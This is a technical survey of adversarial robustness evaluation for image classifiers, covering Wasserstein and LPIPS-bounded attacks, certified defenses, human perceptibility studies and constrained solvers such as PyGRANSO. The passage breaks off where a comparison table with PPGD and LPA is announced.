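If training against a weak attack makes a model robust only to that attack, training against a stronger one should produce a better defense. Wu and colleagues tested this by training with Frank-Wolfe. They used a radius of 0.3 and 40 attack iterations per batch for MNIST, and a radius of 0.005 and up to 30 iterations for CIFAR-10. They then took the lowest accuracy under projected Sinkhorn, exact projection and Frank-Wolfe.

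| Data set and test radius | Training attack | Unaltered images | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | Projected Sinkhorn | 97.3% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | Frank-Wolfe | 95.8% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | Projected Sinkhorn | 81.7% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | Frank-Wolfe | 82.6% | 56.8% |

The MNIST gain is very large and came with a 1.5-point drop in ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 gain is smaller and harder to interpret, because the training radii differed as well as the optimizers. Wong and colleagues let the radius grow from 0.01, twice the test radius, to 0.38 during each attack and trained on the first error found. The Frank-Wolfe model was trained at the test radius.

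The new CIFAR-10 model also shows signs of partly overfitting to Frank-Wolfe, the attack it was trained with. Against the model trained with projected Sinkhorn, Frank-Wolfe was slightly stronger than exact projection, leaving 41.2% accuracy compared with 42.2%. Against the Frank-Wolfe model it was clearly weaker, leaving 62.6% compared with 56.8%. Another strong optimizer might therefore push the 56.8% lower. On MNIST, the training collapsed when Wu and colleagues raised the radius to 0.4 or 0.5.

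Hu and colleagues also trained new models, with a radius that grew from 0.1 to 10. Under their attack at the scaled radius of 100, the new MNIST model had 81% accuracy and the new CIFAR-10 model had 52%, compared with 39% and 20% for the older models. But under the older attack, the new models did worse than the older ones at large radii. Hu and colleagues suspect that the older models had overfitted to that attack. Making their own networks larger didn't close the gap.

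They then tested fixed shifts, rotations and blurs, the kind of everyday changes that motivated the Wasserstein distance. The training brought little benefit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after a 20% shift was 81.7% for the robust model and 93.6% for the standard one. Blurring was the main exception. With a kernel three pixels wide, the robust model scored 69.5% and the standard model 35.1%. The robust model also did somewhat better after 20-degree rotations, scoring 70.6% against the standard model's 64.1%.

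### A defense that stays at 43%

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues report that their own attack reduces their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 52% at radius 100 to 43% at radius 200, but no further at 400, 800 or 1600. This plateau should worry anyone who wants to use the model as a benchmark. The MNIST model's accuracy falls from 67% to 1% over the same range, as one would expect. The appendix discusses step size but not the plateau.

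Genuine robustness is a poor explanation. An eightfold increase in the budget adds many images to the threat set. The model would have to classify all of them correctly for 43% of the test set, yet still lose 9 points between 100 and 200.

Limiting transport plans to local 5-by-5 windows can make an attack plateau, because increasing the radius beyond the longest move in the window has no effect. Wong and colleagues saw this with 3-by-3 windows, where the longest move is 1.41. When they attacked an MNIST model with provable L∞ robustness, the model's accuracy stopped falling at 41%, at a radius of 1.83. Their attacks performed about as well with 5-by-5 windows as with larger ones.

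The longest move in a 5-by-5 window is 2.83 pixels, while a scaled radius of 1600 is at most 1.56 on CIFAR-10. At a scaled radius of 200, the attack can move at most about 20% of the mass by one pixel, so most of the space in the windows is unused. The windows could still keep some images out of reach, but they can't easily explain why accuracy stops falling at such a small radius.

A stuck attack better explains the plateau. A model can learn a loss that is nearly flat around its training images, which leaves a gradient attack without a useful direction at any budget. Raising the step size from 0.02 to 0.08 lowered the plateau only from 44% to 42%.

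A more mundane possible explanation is that the attack never searched the larger balls. If it raises its radius in stages and runs out of iterations near 200, the accuracy recorded for those balls would be copied from the last radius it reached. This would be consistent with the four identical figures in a row.

A Gaussian blur five pixels wide, which fits inside a 5-by-5 window, also lowered this model's accuracy to 35.1%. It changed CIFAR-10 images by an average Wasserstein distance of 1.6. If Hu and colleagues scaled by 1,024 pixel positions, the radius of 1600 equals a distance of 1.56, so a fixed blur, with no search, beat the optimized attack at nearly the same distance. If they scaled by 3,072 values, the radius is only 0.52 and the blur lies outside the ball.

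I suspect the attack got stuck or stopped too early. One could check this by running exact projection on the surviving images, or by trying images that already fool another model. The 43% at radius 1600 is a valid upper bound, but probably a very loose one.

The results of Wu and colleagues include a similar warning sign, accuracy that rises with the budget. Against the older MNIST model, projected Sinkhorn with less entropy left 82.7% accuracy at radius 0.3, 85.2% at 0.4 and 90.5% at 0.5.

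### Certified lower bounds

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no image in the ball causes an error. Levine and Feizi gave the first such proofs for Wasserstein attacks. Their method builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They add the noise to the flows of mass between neighboring pixels, because a Wasserstein attack changes those flows by a limited amount in L1 norm.

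The proof compares the noise before and after an attack. With Laplace noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift of length $\rho$ changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$. The winning label's share of the votes can shrink by that factor and a rival's can grow by it. The winner is therefore safe if its share is at least $e^{2\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$ times any rival's. Flows measure distance along rows and columns, so converting to straight-line distance costs another factor of $\sqrt2$. If $p$ is a lower bound on the winner's share, the certified radius is

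$$\varepsilon_{\text{cert}} = \frac{\sigma}{4}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Levine and Feizi estimate $p$ from 10,000 noisy copies at 95% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, $p$ is only about 0.9997, which limits the certified radius to about $2\sigma$. Certifying a radius of 0.1 on MNIST therefore requires $\sigma$ to be at least 0.05. Four flows meet at each inner pixel, so the noise there has a standard deviation of about 0.1, ten times the mass of a fully white pixel in a typical digit. Much of this noise cancels between neighbors because each flow moves mass from one pixel to the next, but the classifier still has to classify a badly damaged image. Smoothing therefore has trouble certifying the radii usually used in attacks on MNIST.

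The certified radii were nevertheless larger than those from noise added directly to pixels. That simpler method uses the fact that an attack of radius $\rho/2$ changes the pixel values by at most $\rho$ in total. Levine and Feizi also found that, for small perturbations on MNIST, their smoothed model was more accurate under attack than existing practical defenses. They measured this advantage with the 2019 attack, so it could shrink under a stronger one, but the certificates would still hold because they don't depend on any attack.

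*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* extends the idea to networks without smoothing. Converting flows into pixel values is a linear operation, so one can merge it into the network's first layer:

$$\tilde W_1 = W_1 A, \qquad \tilde b_1 = W_1 R + b_1 .$$

Here $W_1$ and $b_1$ are the layer's original weights and biases, $A$ converts flows into pixel changes, and $R$ is a fixed reference image. Any existing proof method for L1 balls can then certify the new network, and the radius it certifies also applies to the Wasserstein ball.

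But the L1 ball also contains flows that would give pixels negative mass, so the method may fail because of images that can't exist. Excluding those flows leaves a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. A complete verifier, which finds a proof whenever one exists, would then give the exact robust radius and close the gap between the two bounds. Searching the polytope takes more computation than searching the L1 ball.

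Wang and colleagues found that Wasserstein smoothing on time series improved accuracy somewhat against small attacks but no longer gave a reasonable defense at perturbations of about 0.06. They concluded that both its certificates and its practical benefit were limited.

### Attacks with one budget for the whole data set

In all of these experiments, the attack has a separate perturbation budget for each image. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) instead studies attacks that share one budget across the data set, with the change to each image measured in an ordinary Lp norm.

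Suppose every image needs a change of 16/255 before the model misclassifies it. If each image may change by at most 8/255, the attacker gets nowhere. If 8/255 only limits the average change, the attacker can change half of the images by 16/255 and leave the rest alone, which brings accuracy down to 50%. In general the limit applies to

$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d(x_i,z_i)^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon .$$

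With $p=1$ this is the average change, and with $p=2$ large changes count for more. As $p$ goes to infinity, the limit applies to every image separately, and the usual threat set returns. (The full method can also divide an image's weight in the data set among several altered versions.)

The attack collects candidate images from existing attacks or from its own search for nearby errors, then uses a linear program to allocate the shared budget. On a CIFAR-10 network with 84.6% ordinary accuracy and an L∞ budget of 8/255, the lowest accuracy was 55.5% with a separate limit for each image, 25.2% with a shared budget and $p=2$, and 12.9% with a shared budget and $p=1$. Most of this drop comes from the larger threat set. A shared budget allows every attack that keeps each image within 8/255, and also allows attacks that exceed 8/255 on some images.

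With $p=2$, an earlier gradient attack that moves each image to a single new point left the same network with 46.7% accuracy. Adding more candidates from that attack and using the linear program to choose among them lowered this to 31.4% under the same limit. The paper also proves that cross-entropy, the loss most attacks maximize, can rank models wrongly, because a model with no robust errors can have a higher worst-case loss than one that almost always fails. Its linear program therefore maximizes the number of errors directly and uses the loss only to find candidates.

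## Attacks bounded by a learned perceptual distance

Exact projection onto the Wasserstein ball is possible but takes a lot of computation. Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS, a perceptual distance whose ball has no exact projection, so their attacks have to approximate the projection or avoid it.

### How LPIPS compares two images

Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) in 2018, after finding that the internal activations of image classifiers match human judgments of similarity well. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version without the weights that Zhang's group had fitted to human judgments.

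The output of layer $l$ is a grid of $w_l$ by $h_l$ positions, with a vector of channel values at each. LPIPS scales every vector to length 1, which gives $\hat g_l(x)$. It then divides by the square root of the grid size, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector:

$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\,\ldots,\,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right), \qquad d(x,z) = \|\phi(x)-\phi(z)\|_2 .$$

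For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the distance compares the outputs of the first five ReLU functions, which replace negative values with zero. Because these outputs are never negative, each layer adds at most 2 to the squared distance, so no two images are more than $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$ apart. Attacks usually limit the distance to 0.5.

The non-convex LPIPS ball can even be disconnected. Suppose that $\phi$ is a single feature that rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's change $t$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as $t$ reaches 2. Three ReLU units can compute this feature. With a bound of 0.5, the changes $t=0$ and $t=2$ are both allowed but $t=1$ is not. The point $t=1$ has two nearest allowed points, 0.5 and 1.5, and a local search that starts slightly to one side of $t=1$ finds only the point on that side.

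### Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent

Both of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks maximize the margin loss, which is the highest score the classifier gives any wrong label minus the score it gives the right one. The loss is positive when the classifier mislabels the input.

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) follows the pattern of PGD. The best step under L2 distance is along the gradient, but under LPIPS it also depends on how strongly each pixel affects the activations. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and $J$ the Jacobian of $\phi$, the table of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel. A small step $\delta$ changes the activations by about $J\delta$, so the best step of LPIPS length $\eta$ solves

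$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|J\delta\|_2\le\eta, \qquad\text{with solution}\quad \delta^\star = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\|J(J^\top J)^{-1}g\|_2}.$$

Take two pixels with $J=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$, $g=(1,1)$ and $\eta=1$. Equal changes to the two pixels raise the loss equally, but changing the first adds ten times as much LPIPS distance. The corrected direction is $(J^\top J)^{-1}g=(0.01,\,1)$, and scaling it to LPIPS length 1 gives a step of about $(0.010,\,0.995)$, which raises the loss by 1.005. A step of the same length along the plain gradient is $(0.0995,\,0.0995)$ and raises the loss by 0.199. The corrected step gains about five times as much because it puts nearly all of the change in the second pixel, where the same change adds less distance.

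For a standard-size ImageNet photo, $J^\top J$ would be as large as a full transport plan, so PPGD never builds it. Instead, the attack solves $J^\top J\delta=g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the products $J^\top Jv$. PPGD approximates $Jv$ by moving the image slightly along $v$ and measuring the change in activations. It then multiplies the result by $J^\top$ with a backward pass through the network.

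Laidlaw and colleagues used five conjugate gradient iterations. In the two-pixel example, one iteration starting from zero would return the plain gradient direction, and two would give the exact answer. On a real image, five iterations find the best step among combinations of only five directions, so PPGD's step lies between the plain gradient and the ideal step.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of bringing an image back into the ball. Bisection moves it along the straight line toward the original until the distance is right, using ten halvings. Newton's method instead follows the slope of the distance,

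$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{d(x,z)-\varepsilon+s}{\|\nabla d\|_2^2}\,\nabla d ,$$

with a small overshoot $s=0.01$, and usually takes two or three steps to get inside. Neither method is sure to find the nearest allowed image.

The choice between bisection and Newton's method can matter a lot. In the two-pixel example, suppose the bound is 1 and the attack has reached a change of $(0.2,\,0.9)$, which is at distance 2.19. Bisection shrinks both entries and returns about $(0.09,\,0.41)$, which raises the loss by 0.50. Newton's method mostly cuts the first entry, which accounts for most of the distance, and returns about $(0.05,\,0.89)$, which raises the loss by 0.94.

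Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two projection methods on a perceptually trained ImageNet-100 model (the dataset keeps every tenth ImageNet class). With AlexNet measuring the distance, the model's accuracy against PPGD was 45.2% with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. In the appendix, they state in one place that they used bisection throughout and in another that they used Newton's method. The main results match the figures for Newton's method.

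### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) uses the penalty on excess distance described earlier. It starts with a weight of $\lambda=0.01$ and runs a full round of gradient steps. If the image ends outside the bound, LPA multiplies $\lambda$ by 10 before the next round. If the image is still outside after five rounds, LPA projects it back within the bound.

In the two-pixel example, the best step increases the loss by 1.005 per unit of distance, so the penalty restrains the search only when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.005. The search therefore moves too far in the first three rounds, where $\lambda$ is 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and comes back in the fourth, where $\lambda=10$.

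LPA follows the plain gradient of the penalized loss, without PPGD's correction to the step direction, and adjusts only the step length. It measures how fast LPIPS changes along the gradient, then scales the step to cover a chosen LPIPS distance, which shrinks from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/10$ during each round.

The plain gradient is less of a handicap here than the example suggests, where it gained only a fifth as much. Once the image is outside the ball and $\lambda$ is large, the slope of the distance dominates the gradient, so the steps do roughly what Newton's projection does and remove the changes that use the most distance. Leaving the ball may also help when the ball has several pieces, because the search can cross the gap between them, where PPGD would pull it back.

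LPA needs no more computation than PPGD. At 40 steps per round, with three projection steps and AlexNet as a separate distance network, the paper's formulas give 605 forward and 405 backward passes for LPA, and 520 of each for PPGD.

### Training against perceptual attacks

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on images from an LPIPS-bounded attack. Running five rounds of LPA for every batch would take too long, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster version, Fast-LPA. It runs a single round of ten steps, raises $\lambda$ smoothly from 1 to 10, and skips the final projection. When the classifier is also the distance network, $T$ steps take $2T+1$ forward and $T+1$ backward passes, whereas PGD takes $T$ of each.

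Without the projection, a Fast-LPA image may lie outside the ball. This makes the attack unsuitable for evaluation, but in training it only has the effect of a somewhat larger bound. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues found that training with a projection at a bound of 0.5 gave about the same model as training without one at 0.4.

PAT aims to make a model robust to attacks that were not used in training. On ImageNet-100, the PAT model correctly classified 32.5% of images under every one of five other attacks: L∞, L2, a JPEG-based attack, one that displaces pixels, and one that recolors them. A model trained on L2 attacks did so for 12.3% of images.

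Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, avoid the projection altogether by perturbing activations instead of pixels. With a single LPIPS layer, the classifier can be written as $f(x)=h(\phi(x))$, where $h$ stands for the remaining layers. The LPIPS attack is then

$$\max_{\delta,\,u}\; \ell\big(h(\phi(x)+u)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|u\|_2\le\varepsilon,\;\; u=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x).$$

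They drop the last condition, so $u$ no longer has to come from any real image. The constraint set is then an L2 ball in activation space, which has a one-line projection. To perturb several layers, they add a separate perturbation at each layer, with its own radius. One gradient step is enough for training.

With one layer, the relaxed set contains every activation change that a permitted image can cause, so a proof that no $u$ in the set causes an error would cover all permitted images. But an error in the relaxed set does not prove that a permitted image causes an error, because there may be no image with those activations. The method therefore suits training and not evaluation.

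Relaxed training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.4 hours for PAT with Fast-LPA. When Kireev and colleagues attacked the models with LPA, theirs was more robust than the PAT model and an L2-trained one. However, they had tuned all the models to handle blur, noise and similar corruptions, which favors much smaller training radii than Laidlaw and colleagues used. The ranking may therefore not hold for models tuned to resist attacks.

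### One threat set, two optimizers

PPGD and LPA search the same threat set, so any difference between their results on one model comes from the optimizers. In the table, both attacks use AlexNet to compute the distance, with a bound of 0.5. "Self-bounded" training measures LPIPS with the classifier's own activations, and "AlexNet-bounded" training measures it with AlexNet's.

| Data set and training | Unaltered images | PPGD | LPA |
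|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-100, PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7% | 31.1% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-100, L2 attacks | 75.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6% | 26.6% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 attacks | 85.0% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, manifold regularization | 72.1% | 8.7% | 9.1% |

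With PPGD as the only attack, the self-bounded ImageNet-100 model would appear to withstand every permitted change on 29.2% of test images. The true figure is at most 2.4%, so PPGD missed errors on at least 26.8% of the test images, which is over nine tenths of the images that appeared robust. On CIFAR-10, PPGD alone gives a figure of 13.1%, which is too high by at least 11 percentage points.

The comparison between models would also have been misleading with PPGD alone. On ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT leads L2 training by seven points under PPGD, but both models fail on almost every input under LPA. The order of the two PAT models also reverses, though by less than a point.

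LPA can't simply replace PPGD, because PPGD can be the stronger attack. Manifold regularization, a defense that doesn't train on attacks, kept 9.1% accuracy under LPA and 8.7% under PPGD. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark that tests models against many kinds of attack, therefore runs both and counts an image as robust only if the model withstands both.

The AlexNet-bounded model's higher score on CIFAR-10 is mostly due to the bound used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with a bound of 1.0 and the self-bounded model with a bound of 0.5. With an AlexNet bound of 0.7, which they considered more comparable, its accuracy fell to 17.8% under PPGD and 4.9% under LPA.

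### Errors in the distance itself

LPIPS uses a neural network, AlexNet, to measure distance, so a strong optimizer may find images that look clearly different from the original but have a small LPIPS distance from it. Such images would show a fault in the distance, not in the classifier.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested self-bounded attacks, which measure distance with the classifier's own activations. These attacks are less able to exploit such a mismatch, because the activations they must change to cause an error are largely the ones that determine the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues halved the bound to 0.25 for these attacks, since AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large as the classifier's. The table gives the accuracy of a PAT model on ImageNet-100.

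| Distance network | Projection | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier itself | Bisection | 43.3% | 39.6% |
| Classifier itself | Newton's method | 49.7% | 53.8% |
| AlexNet | Bisection | 45.2% | 4.2% |
| AlexNet | Newton's method | 28.7% | 2.4% |

LPA has a large advantage only when AlexNet measures the distance. This is consistent with LPA exploiting AlexNet's blind spots but doesn't prove it, because halving the bound matches the two distances only roughly and the self-bounded attacks could be failing for other reasons. Changing only the projection method changed LPA's self-bounded result by 14 points, so at least one of those runs missed many errors.

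Self-bounded attacks also can't be used to rank models, because each model defines its own threat set. A network whose activations change a lot under harmless alterations would have a smaller set of permitted images, which might make it look more robust.

### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how visible the attacks were to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw an original image and an attacked version in random order, each for one second with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and then judged whether the two were the same. When the images were identical, participants called 4.1% of the pairs different.

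| Attack and bound | Pairs called different | Success against a PAT model |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD, 0.25 | 7% | 47.9% |
| PPGD, 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| PPGD, 1.0 | 25% | 91.8% |
| LPA, 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |
| LPA, 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |
| LPA, 1.0 | 45% | 100.0% |

At every bound, people noticed LPA's changes more often than PPGD's. PPGD may leave part of its budget unused, as projected Sinkhorn did, or LPA may find visible changes that LPIPS underrates. Comparing the average LPIPS distance of the two sets of images would help distinguish these explanations.

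The objection therefore has some force, but it can't explain the whole gap. LPA at a bound of 0.5 is about as visible as PPGD at 1.0, yet it succeeds more often (98.4% versus 91.8%). If we assume that every LPA image people noticed at 0.5 was a successful attack, and no longer count those as successes, LPA still succeeds on about 71% of all images. That is slightly more than PPGD's full success rate of 68.6% at the same bound. This calculation is rough because the visibility figures come from a sample of images.

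Whether people notice a change is also a strict test. A person may see that two photos of a dog differ slightly and still call both dogs, so the classifier's errors on many of the images where people noticed a change are real errors too.

Across all seven attacks in the study, LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with visibility. LPIPS correlated with visibility better than L2 distance did, even when computed with an untrained network. Each data point in the 0.94 correlation is an average for one attack at one bound, so the result supports using LPIPS to set comparable bounds for different attacks. It doesn't show that LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular image. That matters because an optimizer searches for exceptions to the average trend.

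*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) argues that automated metrics predict human perception poorly and that researchers should test attacks with human participants. The study collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people, who had to pass checks for color blindness and comprehension. It tested six attacks with no pixel-space Lp bound, three that change colors and three that use diffusion models, and none produced imperceptible images by the study's standard. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from four of the attacks, so the paper suggests using it as a first screen before the human test.

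### Attacks on the perceptual metric

If a perceptual distance is too small for a visible change, the threat set includes images it shouldn't, and measured robustness comes out too low. A distance that is too large for an invisible change excludes images that belong in the set, so the model looks more robust to invisible changes than it is. Most published attacks on LPIPS show distances that are too large.

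Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value that increase the LPIPS distance from the original image as much as possible. This distance exceeded 0.5 for nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images. Ghazanfari and colleagues call a change of 0.05 nearly imperceptible, which is debatable because it equals 12.75 on the scale from 0 to 255, and participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of L∞ attacks with a limit of 8 on the same scale.

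Ghildyal and Liu (2023) give stronger evidence in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*. They took 12,227 sets of images in which every human rater had agreed which of two altered versions was closer to a reference, then perturbed the closer version until the metric rated it farther. Common attacks could flip the judgment of every metric they tested, including LPIPS, with changes that are hard to see. They question whether LPIPS is a sound bound for attacks.

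R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS with layer weights trained on attacked images. Ghazanfari and colleagues ran PPGD and LPA with R-LPIPS in place of LPIPS as the distance. At a bound of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy for the self-bounded PAT model fell from 13.1% to 3.1% under PPGD and from 2.1% to 0.0% under LPA. For the AlexNet-bounded model, it fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA.

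The R-LPIPS paper describes its new attacks as stronger, but they also use a different threat set. R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS to the same attacked images, so an R-LPIPS ball of radius 0.5 probably contains many more images than an LPIPS ball of the same radius. The new attacks' changes appear invisible in the examples shown, but a fair comparison would first set the two bounds so that the attacks are equally visible, as Laidlaw and colleagues did across attacks.

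### Newer metrics and attacks

DreamSim, a metric from 2023, compares images by the combined outputs of three large vision networks. It agrees with people better than LPIPS does but is no harder to fool. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, trained a network to imitate it under the restriction that its output never changes by more than its input does. This guarantees

$$|d(x,z)-d(x+\delta,z)| \le \|\delta\|_2 .$$

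Setting $z=x$ shows that a change of L2 length $\varepsilon$ gives a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. A LipSim ball therefore contains the L2 ball of the same radius. The guarantee has no lower bound, so a visible change could still get a very small distance.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and fine-tuned it on human judgments of image similarity. The table shows how often each metric picks the image that people found more similar to a reference in NIGHTS and BAPPS, two collections of such judgments. The attacker may change each pixel value of the reference by up to 4/255.

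| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, fine-tuned | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

The robust CLIP metric is nearly as accurate as DreamSim without an attack and far more accurate under attack. But its accuracy on BAPPS under attack is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

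Croce and colleagues also showed that a metric can assign a small distance to images that look very different, an error that LPA could exploit. They altered images that a content filter should block so that the metric would place them close to harmless ones. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the share of these images that DreamSim still matched to other blocked images fell from 95.6% to 5.4%. For a robust CLIP metric without the fine-tuning, the share fell from 92.2% to 75.0%.

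*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust features for a related purpose, finding realistic changes to an image that alter a classifier's decision. It measures small steps by how much they change the activations of a robust network. This gives the matrix $J^\top J$, as in PPGD, but $J$ now maps changes in an image generator's inputs to changes in the robust activations. The measure assigns large distances to noise-like changes that robust training suppresses, so the search is less likely to use them.

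An evaluator could use a robust metric in PPGD or LPA, since both need only its activations and gradients. The evaluator would have to run new tests with people to set the radius, because a distance of 0.5 means something different for each metric.

Some recent attack papers report LPIPS only after the search. *DASH* (2025), which combines existing Lp attacks, lists average LPIPS alongside its success rates. These averages help compare image quality, but they don't define a threat set, so they can't give robust accuracy at an LPIPS radius. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits how much an L1 attack may change any pixel value. On ImageNet, a limit of 4/255 lowered one attack's median LPIPS by about 68%. The paper treats this as lower measured distortion, not as evidence that people wouldn't notice the change.

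## General constrained solvers for perceptual distances

Laidlaw and colleagues designed PPGD and LPA for LPIPS. More general solvers accept any distance that has a gradient almost everywhere, including LPIPS and measures of color and structure. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) describes one of them, the free solver PyGRANSO. The user specifies the variables, objective and constraints, and the software computes the gradients. PyGRANSO can handle the many kinks that ReLU functions create in a classifier, whereas most general-purpose solvers need smooth functions.

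PyGRANSO was slow and often found poor solutions when applied directly to attacks. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) fixed this with a few changes in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* and named the result PyGRANSO with constraint folding (PWCF). Liang and colleagues developed and tested it further in 2023.

### A small quadratic problem at every step

PyGRANSO minimizes, so the objective for an attack is $f=-L$, the loss with its sign reversed. Each constraint has the form $c_i(z)\le 0$. For an LPIPS limit, this is $d(x,z)-\varepsilon\le 0$. The solver measures progress with

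$$\varphi(z) = \omega f(z) + \sum_i \max\big(0,\,c_i(z)\big).$$

The weight $\omega$ multiplies the objective, so lowering it makes the constraints count for more. To find a step $p$, the solver replaces the objective and the constraints with straight-line approximations and solves

$$\min_{p,\;s\ge0}\; \omega\nabla f^\top p + \sum_i s_i + \tfrac12 p^\top H p \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i+\nabla c_i^\top p \le s_i .$$

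Here $s_i$ is the violation that would remain after the step if the approximations were exact. The matrix $H$ estimates the curvature of $\varphi$ from how its gradient changed over earlier steps, which makes the method quasi-Newton. Solving a sequence of these problems is called sequential quadratic programming.

The solver then checks whether the step would reduce the violation enough. If not, it computes the step for $\omega=0$, which ignores the objective, and lowers $\omega$ until the real step achieves a fixed share of the reduction from the $\omega=0$ step. A line search then picks a step length that lowers $\varphi$, so the user has no step size to tune. PyGRANSO can adjust $\omega$ at every step, whereas LPA adjusts its penalty only after a full round of steps.

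The weight never goes back up, which makes the solver sensitive to scale. If the objective is tiny compared with the initial violation, the solver reduces the constraint violation and hardly changes the objective.

### Folding the constraints and clipping the loss

Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 takes two constraints per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. The quadratic problem has one multiplier for each constraint, so it becomes expensive. Constraint folding combines them into one:

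$$\Big\| \max\big(0,\; (-z,\; z-1)\big) \Big\|_2 \le 0 .$$

For pixel values of 1.03, −0.04 and 0.5, the violations are 0.03, 0.04 and 0, and the folded violation is 0.05. The folded violation is zero only when every pixel is in range, so folding doesn't change the threat set. Folding adds a kink at the edge of the set, which would be a problem for a solver that needs smooth functions.

Folding also helps with L∞ limits. The gradient of an L∞ distance involves only the pixels with the largest change, so the solver may correct just a few pixels at a time. Writing the limit as a separate constraint on each pixel avoids this but adds thousands of constraints, which folding then combines. In one CIFAR-10 example from the 2022 paper, only the version with both per-pixel constraints and folding finished within ten minutes.

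The second change is a cap on the loss. Cross-entropy and the margin loss have no upper limit, so the solver can keep raising the loss while the image stays outside the threat set. Liang and colleagues cap the margin loss at 0.01, since any positive value already means an error. They cap cross-entropy at $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, which is about 2.3 for CIFAR-10. When cross-entropy exceeds $\ln K$, the true label has a probability below $1/K$, so some other label must have a higher one. Above the cap, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero, so the solver only has to bring the image back into the set.

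### Restarts and a test for when to stop

A search can still end at a poor local optimum, so PWCF starts from ten random points. For the perceptual attacks, it runs each for 40 iterations. It then picks the run with the best objective among those that satisfy the constraints, or the one with the smallest violation if none do, and continues it for up to 400 more iterations. This takes at most 800 iterations, compared with 4,000 for ten full runs.

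Most attacks stop after a preset number of steps, which is 100 per run in AutoAttack. Liang and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's attacks for up to 500 steps on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-100. The best result came at widely different steps for different images, often after step 100. Even the longer limits were too short for some images.

PyGRANSO instead stops when the constraint violation is small and the image is close to a stationary point, where no small step improves the objective without breaking a constraint. To test for stationarity, it collects gradients from recent steps and looks for a weighted combination that is close to zero. Checking whether a single gradient is close to zero works for a smooth function without constraints, but it fails at a kink. For example, the function $|t|$ has slope 1 just to the right of its minimum and −1 just to the left.

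If the solver reaches its iteration limit first, the user can decide whether to continue based on the two measurements. Liang and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.01, so an image at an LPIPS distance of 0.51 can pass a limit of 0.5. An evaluator who needs a strict bound could set the limit to 0.49.

The stationarity test catches searches that stop before reaching a stationary point, but passing it doesn't mean that the attack found the worst case. Liang and colleagues give the example of maximizing $\max(t,0)^2$ for $t$ between −1 and 1. The slope at $t=0$ is zero, so a search that starts there would stop immediately, although the maximum is at $t=1$. An attack on a model with a nearly flat loss around its test images could pass the test in the same way.

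### Comparison with PPGD and LPA

Liang and colleagues attacked an AlexNet-bounded PAT model on the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100, with an LPIPS limit of 0.5. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if it causes an error and keeps the image within the limit.

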